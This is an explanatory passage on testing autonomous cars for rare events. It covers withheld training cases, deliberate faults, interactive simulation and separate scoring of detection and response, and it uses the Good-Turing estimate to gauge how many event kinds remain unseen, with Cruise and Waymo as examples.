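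Engineers can create surprises by withholding something from the developers' model. For example, they could remove every example of people on crutches from the training data, then check whether the finished system raises an alarm and whether it slows down when it encounters someone on crutches. They can also introduce faults on purpose, such as deleting a pedestrian from the software's memory just before a collision or shifting the car's map position by two metres. Such a test would have put Cruise's software in a situation close to its accident. People outside the design team, such as firefighters and road crews, should choose some of the cases and keep them secret until the test.

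Waymo uses simulations in which other traffic reacts to its car, so that it can rehearse events too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. These are better than replayed recordings for testing a fallback such as a sudden stop, because a recording can't show that the driver behind might swerve in response. But engineers also build the simulator, so it may leave out the same possibilities as the car's model.

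The tests should score detection and response separately. A system may recognise floodwater and still drive into it, or brake safely for an object it has labelled wrongly. The response score should also count the harm done by stopping when nothing was wrong, because otherwise a system that stops at everything will look safest.

Testers can even estimate how much they have not yet seen. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

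P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events

If a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds appear only once, about 4 per cent of the next unusual events will be of a new kind. This estimate depends on how finely the testers divide events into kinds, and it assumes that the future resembles the log, which stops being true when the fleet expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to more cities. An operator entering a new city or starting to use freeways should therefore start a new log, and keep speeds low and remote staff plentiful until new kinds of event become rare.
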